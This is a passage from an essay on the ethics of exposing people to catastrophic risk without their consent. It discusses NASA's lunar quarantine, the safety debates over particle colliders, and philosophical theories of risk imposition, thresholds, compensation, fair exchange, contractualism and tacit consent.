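NASA's concern for the crew was reasonable, since an astronaut had nearly drowned after an earlier splashdown. But NASA's own odds make the decision look doubtful. Suppose lifting the sealed capsule had a 1 in 100 chance of killing all three men, or 0.03 deaths on average. A one in a billion chance of a plague that killed all 3.6 billion people then alive amounts to 3.6 deaths on average. On those figures, lifting the capsule was worth the danger if it reduced the average deaths from a plague by 1%, or 0.036. Most imaginable lunar microbes would have done far less harm than that, and many NASA engineers did not believe they existed. Still, NASA put the volunteers' safety first, although launch rules normally let volunteers bear much more risk than outsiders.

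In a full rehearsal in March 1969, every section of the laboratory had at least one leak. Staff signed the last certificate of readiness less than a day before splashdown, and no inspector checked that NASA had made the changes the committee wanted. After the crew returned, salt water inside their isolation suits suggested that the suits had leaked. NASA's rules also allowed a seriously ill astronaut to leave quarantine for a hospital, which would have released any infection that had caused the illness.

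In a 2023 study in the journal *Isis*, Dagomar Degroot, a historian at Georgetown University, found many more of these breaches than historians had recognised. Carter counted six laboratory staff whom NASA had to quarantine, while Deccan Herald, reporting on Degroot's study, put the number of exposed workers at 24. Degroot wrote that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". IFLScience quoted John Rummel, who once ran NASA's efforts to prevent such contamination, as saying "we would have been toast" if the Moon had held organisms able to breed in the ocean.

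NASA told reporters before the flight that it was taking every precaution. *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* describes research by Degroot indicating that officials knew the quarantine would probably not hold. Scoles reported in *Cosmic luck* that the agency largely hid the breaches from the public. The Moon turned out to harbor no dangerous microbes, as officials had expected, but that does not excuse the false reassurance, because people who heard it had no reason to demand a better quarantine or a delay.

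The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) gives another reason for the lapses. Many of the laboratory's scientists thought the Moon was obviously sterile, and saw little point in strict rules in Houston after the capsule had opened in the Pacific. The report recommends that managers of a Mars sample mission not be able to override such protections for operational convenience.

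### Particle colliders

Particle colliders smash protons or atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), newspapers reported fears that it could destroy the world. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three supposed ways this could happen. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that made life impossible. Or it might produce a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

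Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one for Brookhaven and one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Both had theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets could not exist. They also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or turning ordinary stars into strange matter. The CERN group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million.

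Kent found serious mistakes in how both groups interpreted their results. The CERN group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their limit works out at 2 in a billion per year, and over 500 million years the expected number of catastrophes could then be as high as

500,000,000 × 0.000000002 = 1.

The limit therefore did not rule out that RHIC would probably destroy the Earth in that time. The Brookhaven group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group removed this wording and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get it reapproved.

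Kent also multiplied the CERN group's limit by the world population of 6 billion, which gives up to 120 deaths on average. The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd". RHIC would surely not have been permitted if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent's reasoning is sound if a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the number of people it would kill on average, as most experts on risk would accept. But 120 is only an upper limit, and, as Kent stressed, the true risk is zero if current physics is right.

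The dispute resumed in 2008, when CERN prepared to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote a new safety study focused on black holes. They argued that any black hole the LHC produced would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it should still keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth long ago. Even if black holes neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The study gives no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano cited a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

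Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and the US Department of Energy in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider. A judge dismissed the case because the American share of the project was too small for the environmental law they relied on to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, finding that Wagner had only a speculative fear of harm and that the US government did not control CERN. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to order an emergency halt. None of these courts decided whether the collider was safe. The governments that fund CERN could have delayed it, but people outside those countries had no vote on the matter.

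### When the safety argument may be wrong

A probability such as 10⁻⁴⁰ is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is correct. Ord and colleagues pointed out that the argument might be wrong, and that the chance of this is often much larger than the probability it produces. The full calculation is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed),

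where the vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the chance that it is flawed is only 1 in 1,000. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe is unlikely, say another 1 in 1,000. Then

P(disaster) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The total chance of disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The effect is far greater for Mangano's figure of 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a million chance of disaster, the total is about one in 10 billion, nearly all of it from the possible flaw.

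Mistakes of this kind happen. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN group's strangelet argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. Nuclear weapons designers had made a more harmful mistake in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo test to release at most 8 megatons, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

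With most estimates, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion is so close to zero that it can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also answered the objection that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also applied their method to their own paper and found that even if there were only a 10% chance that they were right, the one in a billion estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

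How much this matters for the LHC depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 deaths on average and that the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought it would be bold to assume without further argument. But a machine can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if several unlikely conditions all held, including that strange matter is stable and that some lumps of it are negatively charged. The chance of disaster given a flaw could therefore be far below 0.15%, although the reasons for thinking each condition unlikely might share a mistake.

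The best response to the problem is to have several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. Giddings and Mangano did this for black holes, and their study is reassuring more for that reason than for any number with forty zeros.

### How these risks differ from a launch

The table multiplies the figures in each case by the number of people alive at the time. It assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and it leaves out future generations.

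| Decision | Probability of catastrophe | People alive | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 3 in a million (limit attributed to Compton) | 2.3 billion | 6,900 |
| Apollo 11 | 1 in 100 million (Mueller's first figure) | 3.6 billion | 36 |
| Apollo 11 | 1 in a billion (Mueller's second figure) | 3.6 billion | 3.6 |
| RHIC, ten years | Below 2 in 100 million (CERN group's limit) | 6 billion | Up to 120 |

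The RHIC limit on the risk to each person is fifty times lower than the one in a million that the FAA allows from a single launch. But the average of 120 deaths is more than a million times the FAA's collective limit, because a collider catastrophe would kill everyone at once. Kent made a similar comparison with British rules on nuclear waste and concluded that a consistent policy would keep the chance of killing everyone well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He suggested a limit of 10⁻²² if the loss of future generations is also counted.

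A launch operator can clear ships and people from the danger area, and a resident who dislikes the risk can move away, at some expense. Nobody could escape a burning atmosphere or be compensated for it. The payments to New Mexico families came shamefully late, but there were still people to receive them and a government to make them. A worldwide catastrophe would leave neither, so the prospect of lawsuits gives nobody a reason to take care.

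The people in charge had another reason for caution, since they and their families would have died too. This probably made them more careful than a company that endangers only strangers. But they were not representative of the people they exposed, most of whom had much less to gain from winning a war, reaching the Moon or making discoveries.

Engineers can learn how often rockets fail by counting failures, as Feynman did for the Shuttle. Nobody can do this for the end of the world, because anyone alive to count will find that it has never happened. Tegmark and Bostrom found this problem in the RHIC case. Even if planets were often destroyed, all surviving observers would live on one that had escaped, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that the danger is low. They used evidence about when planets form to avoid this problem, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per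 year. But their estimate depends on a long chain of reasoning that could be wrong.

Some people involved in collider policy suggested comparing the risk with that of an asteroid strike large enough to wipe out humanity, which Kent estimated at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. On this view, a much smaller artificial risk is acceptable. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. He wanted governments to agree on a limit on acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in it.

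## Is it wrong to expose people to risk without their consent?

Many people would say that the leaders of the Trinity test had no right to gamble with everyone else's lives, however small the danger and however well the test turned out. People make the same complaint on a smaller scale about rockets and nuclear plants. It can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Each person has a claim that others not expose her to serious risk without her consent.
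2. The activity exposes some people to such a risk.
3. Neither they nor anyone entitled to act for them has consented.
4. So the activity wrongs them.

A claim here is something others owe to a particular person. If they ignore it, they wrong her, whether or not they make the world worse. Engineers can check step 2. Step 3 depends partly on whether tacit, hypothetical or collective consent can stand in for asking each person. But the argument gets its moral force from step 1, which is harder to defend than it looks because nearly everything people do exposes someone else to some chance of harm.

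### Risks that never turn into harm

Suppose A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at B's head while B is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that A's act has the usual features of a rights violation. However much A enjoyed it, that would not justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state may punish A. But B was not harmed, so a right not to be harmed cannot explain why the act was wrong. It is natural to conclude that B also has a right that others not expose him to risk.

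Anyone who judges acts purely by their results has to deny that exposing people to risk is wrong when no harm follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load unless someone reinforces it. If nobody does and the bridge holds, this view implies that the decision not to reinforce it was right, which few people would accept. It also implies that nobody could criticise NASA's leaky lunar quarantine once the Moon had turned out to be lifeless.

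In her essay "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. One objection is that both cannot be true, since she caused the death by turning on the stove. Her position is still attractive, because it is terrible to have caused a death, yet nobody could reasonably have told her not to cook.

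Thomson also discussed people who repeatedly impose risks and never cause any harm. In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that even risks that never lead to harm, or "pure" risks, need a justification because they set back a person's interest in autonomy. He compares a risk to a trap laid where someone might walk. Even if she never steps on it or learns that it is there, she has fewer safe options. He accepts that some risks don't have this effect. For example, a trap in a remote forest doesn't reduce the safe options of someone who lives and works in a city.

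Two reviewers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, sympathised with Oberdiek's conclusion but doubted his explanation. One imagined a revolver pointed at a person eating dinner. Once the gun has clicked harmlessly, her options are the same as before, so it is hard to see what she has lost. The other imagined a man who plans to stay in his chair. A gunman who aims at the chair closes off only the option of sitting still, while a device that would kill the man if he moved closes off all the others. On Oberdiek's account the device should be the greater wrong because it closes off more options, but the gunman is far more likely to kill him.

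In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, Thomas Rowe argues that a risk of harm is not itself a harm, whether one understands risk subjectively or objectively. He may well be right, but a pure risk could still wrong someone. On the autonomy view of consent, even a life-saving transfusion wrongs a patient who refused it. Similarly, when A plays Russian roulette on B without B's consent, A treats B's life as A's to gamble with. That is a good objection to what A did, whichever chamber held the bullet and however many options B had left.

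### The paralysis objection

If step 1 covers every risk, however small, it forbids almost everything. Making toast creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Driving and flying create larger risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if everyone exposed had to consent, any resident could veto anyone else's driving in her town, and residents could all block each other. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

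Goodwill would not solve it. Suppose each of a town's 50,000 residents is 99.99% likely to let a newcomer drive there. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.7%.

If everyone exposed to a risk could veto it, the most cautious or most stubborn person could block almost any decision. This wouldn't even keep people safe, because that person could block the ambulances others will need, on the grounds that ambulances endanger other road users.

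The objection refutes the claim that people have a right to refuse every risk. But step 1 covers only serious risks, so its defenders need a way to tell which risks require consent.

### A probability threshold

The obvious fix is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain level. The FAA's limit of one in a million per launch is a threshold of this kind.

Robert Nozick gave the classic statement of the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern defence of strong individual rights. He asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate someone's rights. Believers in natural rights have no obvious basis for permitting risks whose expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) falls below some limit, because they recognise no such minimum for harms that are certain. They hold that stealing even a penny or a pin violates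 the owner's rights.

Regulators can accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold, as they do with speed limits. But some acts below any plausible threshold still seem clearly wrong. Smith supposes that the threshold is one in 500,000. A puts one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at B. If each revolver has six chambers, B's risk of being shot is one in 600,000, so under that threshold A has violated no right. Yet A still may not do this for fun, and a bystander may stop him.

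A threshold also gives people a reason to spread risks out. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure, or in a river, where each of a million people downstream would have a one in a million chance. If the threshold is between these figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, even though dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. The FAA avoids this result by also capping collective risk, but a cap on the total is not a right that any particular resident holds.

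Nozick noticed a related problem. Separate acts by different people may each carry too little risk of harm to cause fear, but together they are frightening. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to decide which to allow. He thought this was especially awkward for a theory that starts from individuals with no central authority over them.

McCarthy prefers to drop the threshold and say that every risk, however slight, infringes a right. He thinks a good enough reason can justify the infringement, just as a dying man may take a drug that belongs to someone else. This view handles the river case well, since dumping there infringes a million people's rights. It is much less convincing in the toast case, because a neighbour's right is worth very little if someone's wish for toast can outweigh it.

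McCarthy also has to explain why playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast. He answers that the roulette player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken, and who plays the same game on B because somebody has promised him toast in return. This man wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better than the first player's.

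Smith proposes measuring some risks by how much explanation the harm would need. If B is shot, nothing needs explaining, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and happened to be in that one. If making toast kills the neighbour, people will ask about faulty wiring, a gas leak and why nobody raised the alarm. On this account, Russian roulette is always high risk, however many revolvers there are, and making toast is low risk.

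This account fits the two cases but would be a poor guide to dangerous technology. When a rocket explodes, engineers always look for a faulty part. So a rocket that failed on 30% of its flights could count as a low risk to the town below it, because each failure would still need an explanation. Smith allows that people might have a right against probable harms as well as a right against unsurprising ones. That would cover the rocket, but it brings back the problem of deciding how probable a harm must be before the right applies.

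### Compensation instead of consent

Another reply is that people may impose risks without consent if they pay compensation. Nozick began with harms in general, asking why people should not be free to do anything to each other as long as they fully compensate their victims.

Nozick objected to relying on compensation partly because risk causes fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises $2,000 if it happens, he will spend the month afraid. Even if the people the stranger injures are also paid for their fear, those he frightens but never injures get nothing. Nozick also objected that compensation that only makes up for the harm gives all the gains from the deal to the person who caused it. A victim who could have bargained beforehand might have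 got much more.

He did not conclude that every act done without consent should be illegal. Sometimes, as with a rocket launch, nobody can find out who the victim will be, or finding out would cost more than the act is worth. He saw three possible policies for risky acts: prohibit them, allow them with compensation for the people actually harmed, or allow them with compensation for everyone exposed.

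Paying everyone exposed is probably the fairest of these, but it is hardly practical. Suppose a launch gives each of a million people a one in a million chance of death, and the operator values a life at $10 million. It would owe each of them

$10,000,000 × 0.000001 = $10.

Working out who was exposed, and by how much, could easily cost more than the payments.

Paying only the victims is much cheaper, but victims who die cannot collect the money. Nozick suggested that people could sell, while alive, the right to any payment due on their death. A company might pay the resident up to $10 for the right to collect $10 million if the rocket kills her. She would get some benefit in advance, but far less than full compensation if she were killed.

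Nozick also thought that people who ban a risky activity can owe compensation to those they stop. If the law forbids an epileptic to drive, it disadvantages him to make other people safer, even though he might never have hurt anyone. They therefore owe him something, such as the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who wants to use an unusually dangerous process and has other ways to make a profit. Residents who got a risky launch site closed would presumably owe its owner nothing either.

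Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities would often give up too much, so compensation for the harm they cause is likely to be an important part of any acceptable compromise. Sune Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* is more pessimistic. It argues that thresholds and compensation both face serious practical problems, and that the problem of paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

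A resident hurt by debris is still much better off if the operator must compensate her without proof of carelessness. But a promise to pay does not give her authority over her own life. The operator still decides whether to endanger her, and somebody else usually decides how much she should be paid.

### Fair exchanges of risk

Most people who endanger others by driving are also in danger from other drivers. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would be willing to let each other impose normal risks of death in return for the freedom to pursue their own ends. Nozick replied that this treats some people unfairly. A child killed by a car, for example, was exposed to the risk of everyone else's driving but didn't live long enough to drive.

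The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed the idea of exchange further. He starts with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but he thinks other considerations can override it. He calls the problem of deciding when they do the exemption problem. Part of his answer is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. The risks and benefits need not be of the same kind. For example, a woman who has never driven still benefits from ambulances and deliveries. Hansson adds that the system may have to make up for inequalities caused by disease and disability, which would help Nozick's epileptic.

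This is the most convincing reply to the paralysis problem. It allows making toast, because everyone benefits from being allowed to cook. It forbids roulette, however many revolvers are used, because B gains nothing from a practice of letting people shoot at him. It also doesn't require a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

It also distinguishes between bystanders whom a probability limit would treat alike. A Florida resident who lives under a flight path probably benefits from the satellites overhead and can vote for people who regulate the launches. The plantation worker in Borneo may get some benefit from satellites too. But abandoned rocket stages are more likely to fall at his latitude than at Beijing's, and he has no similar way to expose people in Beijing to risk for his own purposes. The risk to him is tiny but could still be unfair.

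One weakness is that "a system" can be defined as broadly as anyone likes. A company that sells joyrides to space could say that its flights belong to modern technology, which has benefited the people under its flight paths. Almost any activity would pass by that standard. It seems better to ask whether the particular activity, or a fairly narrow group of similar ones, benefits the people it endangers. Many useful activities would then fail this test unless their operators shared more of the gains or reduced the risk.

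The purpose of the activity matters too. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) compares two people who drive a little too fast, one to get an injured stranger to hospital and prevent chronic pain, the other only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Pedestrians face the same danger from both, but the first driver has a much better excuse. Knutsson thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to terrible harm without their consent for the sake of a "pure benefit", one that relieves nothing bad. On this view, a rocket carrying tourists is harder to defend than one carrying a disaster-warning satellite.

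Hansson's condition also leaves open who decides what is to a person's advantage. A resident might prefer fewer satellites and a quieter sky. Even if the government is right that the exchange is good for her, she hasn't agreed to it.

Step 1 is therefore too broad. More plausibly, each person has a claim that others not expose her to serious risk without her consent, unless the exposure is part of a fair exchange that benefits her and they have taken reasonable precautions. The argument can still succeed, but only for activities that fail either condition.

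### Judging a risk before or after the event

Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other*, offers another way to decide which risks are acceptable. According to Scanlon, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, and small complaints from many people can't be added up to outweigh one person's large complaint. A contractualist would therefore save one person's life rather than spare any number of others a mild headache.

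It is less clear what counts as a person's complaint when nobody knows who will be hurt. An *ex ante* contractualist looks at each person's prospects before the event, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of death gives someone a complaint a thousandth as strong as certain death would. An *ex post* contractualist looks at how people will end up, so if someone is going to die, that person's complaint counts in full.

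*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the difference with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If doctors use the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one almost certainly will.

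An *ex post* contractualist chooses the vaccine that paralyses, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick disagrees. Suppose there were only one child, Ann, and that life with a paralysed leg would be worth 8 to her on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. The riskier vaccine would be worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

So anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the riskier vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that doctors can justify this choice to each child, including those who later die, because it was in that child's best interest when the doctors had to choose.

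Scanlon originally took the *ex post* view. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he treated a low probability of harm as affecting how much care people must take, not as weakening the victim's complaint. He later changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's article. James Lenman had also argued that contractualism could help explain why people might reasonably accept a risk of a harm that nobody may inflict on them directly, though he found it hard to say exactly what "directly" means.

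On the *ex ante* view, whether a vaccine is acceptable can depend on whether doctors know which children it will fail. Suppose a third vaccine is certain to fail in exactly 1,000 children with a particular gene and to protect all the others. If the doctors know who the 1,000 are, Frick would reject it in favour of the vaccine that paralyses, because those children face certain death. Rüger then supposes that the doctors tested everyone but lost the records. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of being one of the 1,000, so the vaccine becomes acceptable on this view. Rüger finds this hard to believe, since the same children will die either way.

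He makes the point more sharply with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot one hostage dead or permanently injure the other 25, which would reduce their lives from 10 to 9.5 on the same scale. If everyone can see that Zeta would be the one to die, a contractualist lets the 25 suffer the injuries. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage's prospects are worth

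(25 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 26 ≈ 9.62

if the villain kills one person, and

(25 × 9.5 + 1 × 10) / 26 ≈ 9.52

if he injures the others. So on the *ex ante* view, covering the boxes makes it right to let Zeta die. Frick could reply that every hostage would sensibly prefer this gamble. That is a fair point, but a contractualist who accepts it has let 25 small injuries outweigh a death, which is what the theory was supposed to prevent.

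The *ex post* view brings back the problem of paralysis. Over the years, aeroplanes are almost certain to kill some people on the ground. If a dead resident's complaint counts in full, no passenger's wish to reach a distant city quickly seems strong enough to outweigh it. In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Holm defends the *ex post* view against recent criticisms but admits that it seems to forbid a range of valuable activities. So its defenders still need something like Scanlon's emphasis on care or Hansson's fair exchange.

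### If only expected benefits matter

Someone who only wants to produce the best results on average avoids the problem of paralysis. She multiplies each benefit and harm by its probability, adds them up, and chooses the act with the highest total, a test that most driving easily passes.

On this view, consent has no independent weight. As *Risk Ethics* points out, it makes no moral difference whether a person accepts a serious danger for some gain or imposes the same danger on someone else for the same gain. There is reason to ask for consent only if asking would improve the results. It may do so because people often know their own interests best, they resent danger that others force on them, and an operator who has to persuade them may take more care.

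The calculation also leaves out how the risk is shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares giving one person a 90% chance of death with giving each of a hundred people a 1% chance. The first option causes 0.9 deaths on average and the second causes 1, so the calculation favours putting all the risk on one person. Many people would think it fairer to share the danger, even if slightly more people die on average. Someone who cares only about expected benefits can reply that those additional deaths are also losses to real people, and that fairness is a poor reason to let more people die.

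### Ten million small risks or one certain death

Suppose engineers must release poisonous gas from a damaged chemical plant. If they send it over a city of ten million people, each resident has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. If they send it the other way, it will certainly kill one farmer, whom nobody can reach in time. Neither the farmer nor the residents have consented.

Over the city, the gas will kill

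10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

people on average, and the chance that it kills nobody is only about 1 in 22,000.

| How the engineers decide | Where they send the gas | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected results | Over the farm | One death is better than ten on average |
| A right against risks above 1 in 100,000 | Over the city | Only the farmer's risk is above the threshold |
| *Ex ante* contractualism | Over the city | Certain death is a million times stronger a complaint than any resident's |
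| *Ex post* contractualism | Over the farm, if numbers can break a tie | Someone is almost certain to die either way, and more people die in the city |

Hansson's condition could support either choice. Being singled out for death is no advantage to the farmer. But suppose that long before the accident, when nobody knew where one would happen, the region had adopted a rule to send gas wherever it would kill the fewest people. That rule would have made nearly everyone safer, perhaps including the farmer. The rule would be much less fair if every chemical plant stood next to farms and supplied only the city.

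The *ex ante* answer looks worse if the certain harm is smaller. In a case from Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, either a Florida man called Bob Johnson will lose his leg to a hazard, or forty million Californians will each face a small risk of death from it. If that risk were one in a million, saving Bob's leg would lead to about forty deaths.

*Ex ante* contractualism is also unstable, because its verdict depends on whether the engineers know who the single victim is. Suppose they know only that he is one of the city's residents, out in the country for the day. Each resident then has a one in ten million chance of being that man, a tenth of the risk from gas over the city, so an *ex ante* contractualist should send the gas over the countryside. But if somebody tells the engineers the man's name, she has to change her mind and accept about ten deaths to save him.

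Ten deaths matter more than one, and knowing who the one person is shouldn't change that. But the farmer has a grievance that nobody in the city has, because the engineers would be choosing her death and she would get nothing from it. Her consent would remove most of that grievance. If she told them over the radio to go ahead, hardly anyone would still want them to gas the city.

### When everyone may die, or nobody knows the odds

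The deaths in the gas example are independent, but a worldwide catastrophe would kill everyone together, and the theories disagree further about that kind of risk. Suppose one technology gives each of the world's roughly 8 billion people an independent one in a million chance of dying, so about 8,000 people will die. Another has a one in a million chance of killing everyone and otherwise hurts no one. Each person faces the same risk from either technology, and the expected number of deaths is about 8,000 in both cases.

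If two technologies expose each person to the same risk of death, but one is certain to cause scattered deaths and the other will probably kill no one but might kill everyone, an *ex ante* contractualist finds them equally objectionable, because each person has the same complaint about both. A probability threshold cannot distinguish them either. Someone who counts expected deaths among people now alive will also be indifferent, but if she includes future generations, the technology that might kill everyone is far worse. An *ex post* contractualist may object more to the scattered deaths, because they are certain to leave victims with full complaints. The catastrophe will probably leave none, and on one version of the theory she discounts a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it. She could then object more strongly to a factory that is sure to kill one person than to an experiment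 with a one in a million chance of ending humanity, which is a serious weakness in a theory meant to protect individuals.

If we count future generations, and they could include enormous numbers of happy people, then even a slight reduction in the chance of extinction might justify putting people now alive in great danger. Knutsson objects that the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist is a pure benefit, and doubts that it can justify exposing others to extreme suffering without their consent. He concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that do not also make large-scale suffering more likely. Readers who think a happy future has great value in itself will find this too restrictive.

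A fair exchange is also harder to arrange when everyone is at risk. Even if the danger is equal, the benefits usually aren't, and the people who gain most are often the ones who decide whether to take the risk.

All these comparisons assume a known probability. If experts can say only that the chance of killing everyone is between one in a billion and one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is between 8 and 800,000. The *ex ante* complaint varies just as widely, and nobody can say whether the risk is above a threshold of one in a million. Smith's test needs no probability, but on its own it would count a burning atmosphere as a low risk even if the chance were uncomfortably large, because such an event would need a lot of explanation.

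Another Jotwell review describes a dispute between Thomson and Oberdiek about which probability matters. Thomson judged risks by the actual facts, even if these become known only later. If physics never allowed the air to catch fire, then on her view the Trinity test put nobody at risk of that. Her approach is of little use to people who have to decide before they know the facts. Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and he adds a duty to take reasonable care in finding out about the risk.

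That duty matters even when nobody can determine the odds of harm. By that standard, the Trinity physicists deserve credit for their cautious calculations, even if they had no right to decide for everyone. NASA deserves criticism for knowingly leaving gaps in its lunar quarantine.

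## What can stand in for each person's consent

Consent defeats the argument that exposing people to risk wrongs them, whether it comes from those people or from someone entitled to act for them. Nobody can ask everyone under a flight path, so defenders of risky projects have looked for substitutes for each person's consent. They say that people consent by their conduct, that people would agree if asked, that payment makes asking unnecessary, or that a group can agree on behalf of its members.

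### Tacit consent

Tacit consent is consent inferred from conduct, such as staying in a place or using a product. John Locke gave the classic account in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), to explain why people who never swore allegiance to a government must still obey it. He argued that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws while there, whether he owns land, lodges for a week or just travels on the highway. A launch operator could similarly argue that the resident has tacitly consented to the risk because she knows about the rockets and has stayed.

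David Hume replied in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract" that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. Staying on board doesn't show that this man accepts the captain's authority, because he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Silence sometimes counts as consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons describes a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks if anyone objects. Nobody does, so they have all agreed. Their silence counts because they know that the chairman is asking for their agreement, how to object and how long they have, and because objecting is easy and nobody will suffer badly for it.

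The resident's case meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody told her that staying would count as agreeing, or gave her a deadline for objecting. She can refuse only by moving house, which could mean losing her job and her friends. Someone who moves in beside an established launch site, after a clear warning and with other homes to choose from, comes closer to consenting, but only to roughly the number of launches they were told about, not to ten times as many. Any children born to them there have not agreed to anything. Nobody can move away from a worldwide danger, so everyone exposed to one is in the position of Hume's sleeping passenger.

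Using a product is better evidence of consent, but only to some risks. A woman who buys a motorcycle knows that she may crash, and she could easily have bought something else. Her use of satellite navigation is weak evidence that she accepts rockets over her house, because the launches would continue even if she stopped using it. She does benefit from the launches, which affects whether the exchange is fair, but accepting a benefit is not the same as agreeing to the risk that comes with it. Nozick remarked that nobody may give a person a book and then grab money from him to pay for it. Use is weaker evidence still if a person needs the product to find work or deal with a bank, because she would lose too much by refusing it.

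### Hypothetical consent

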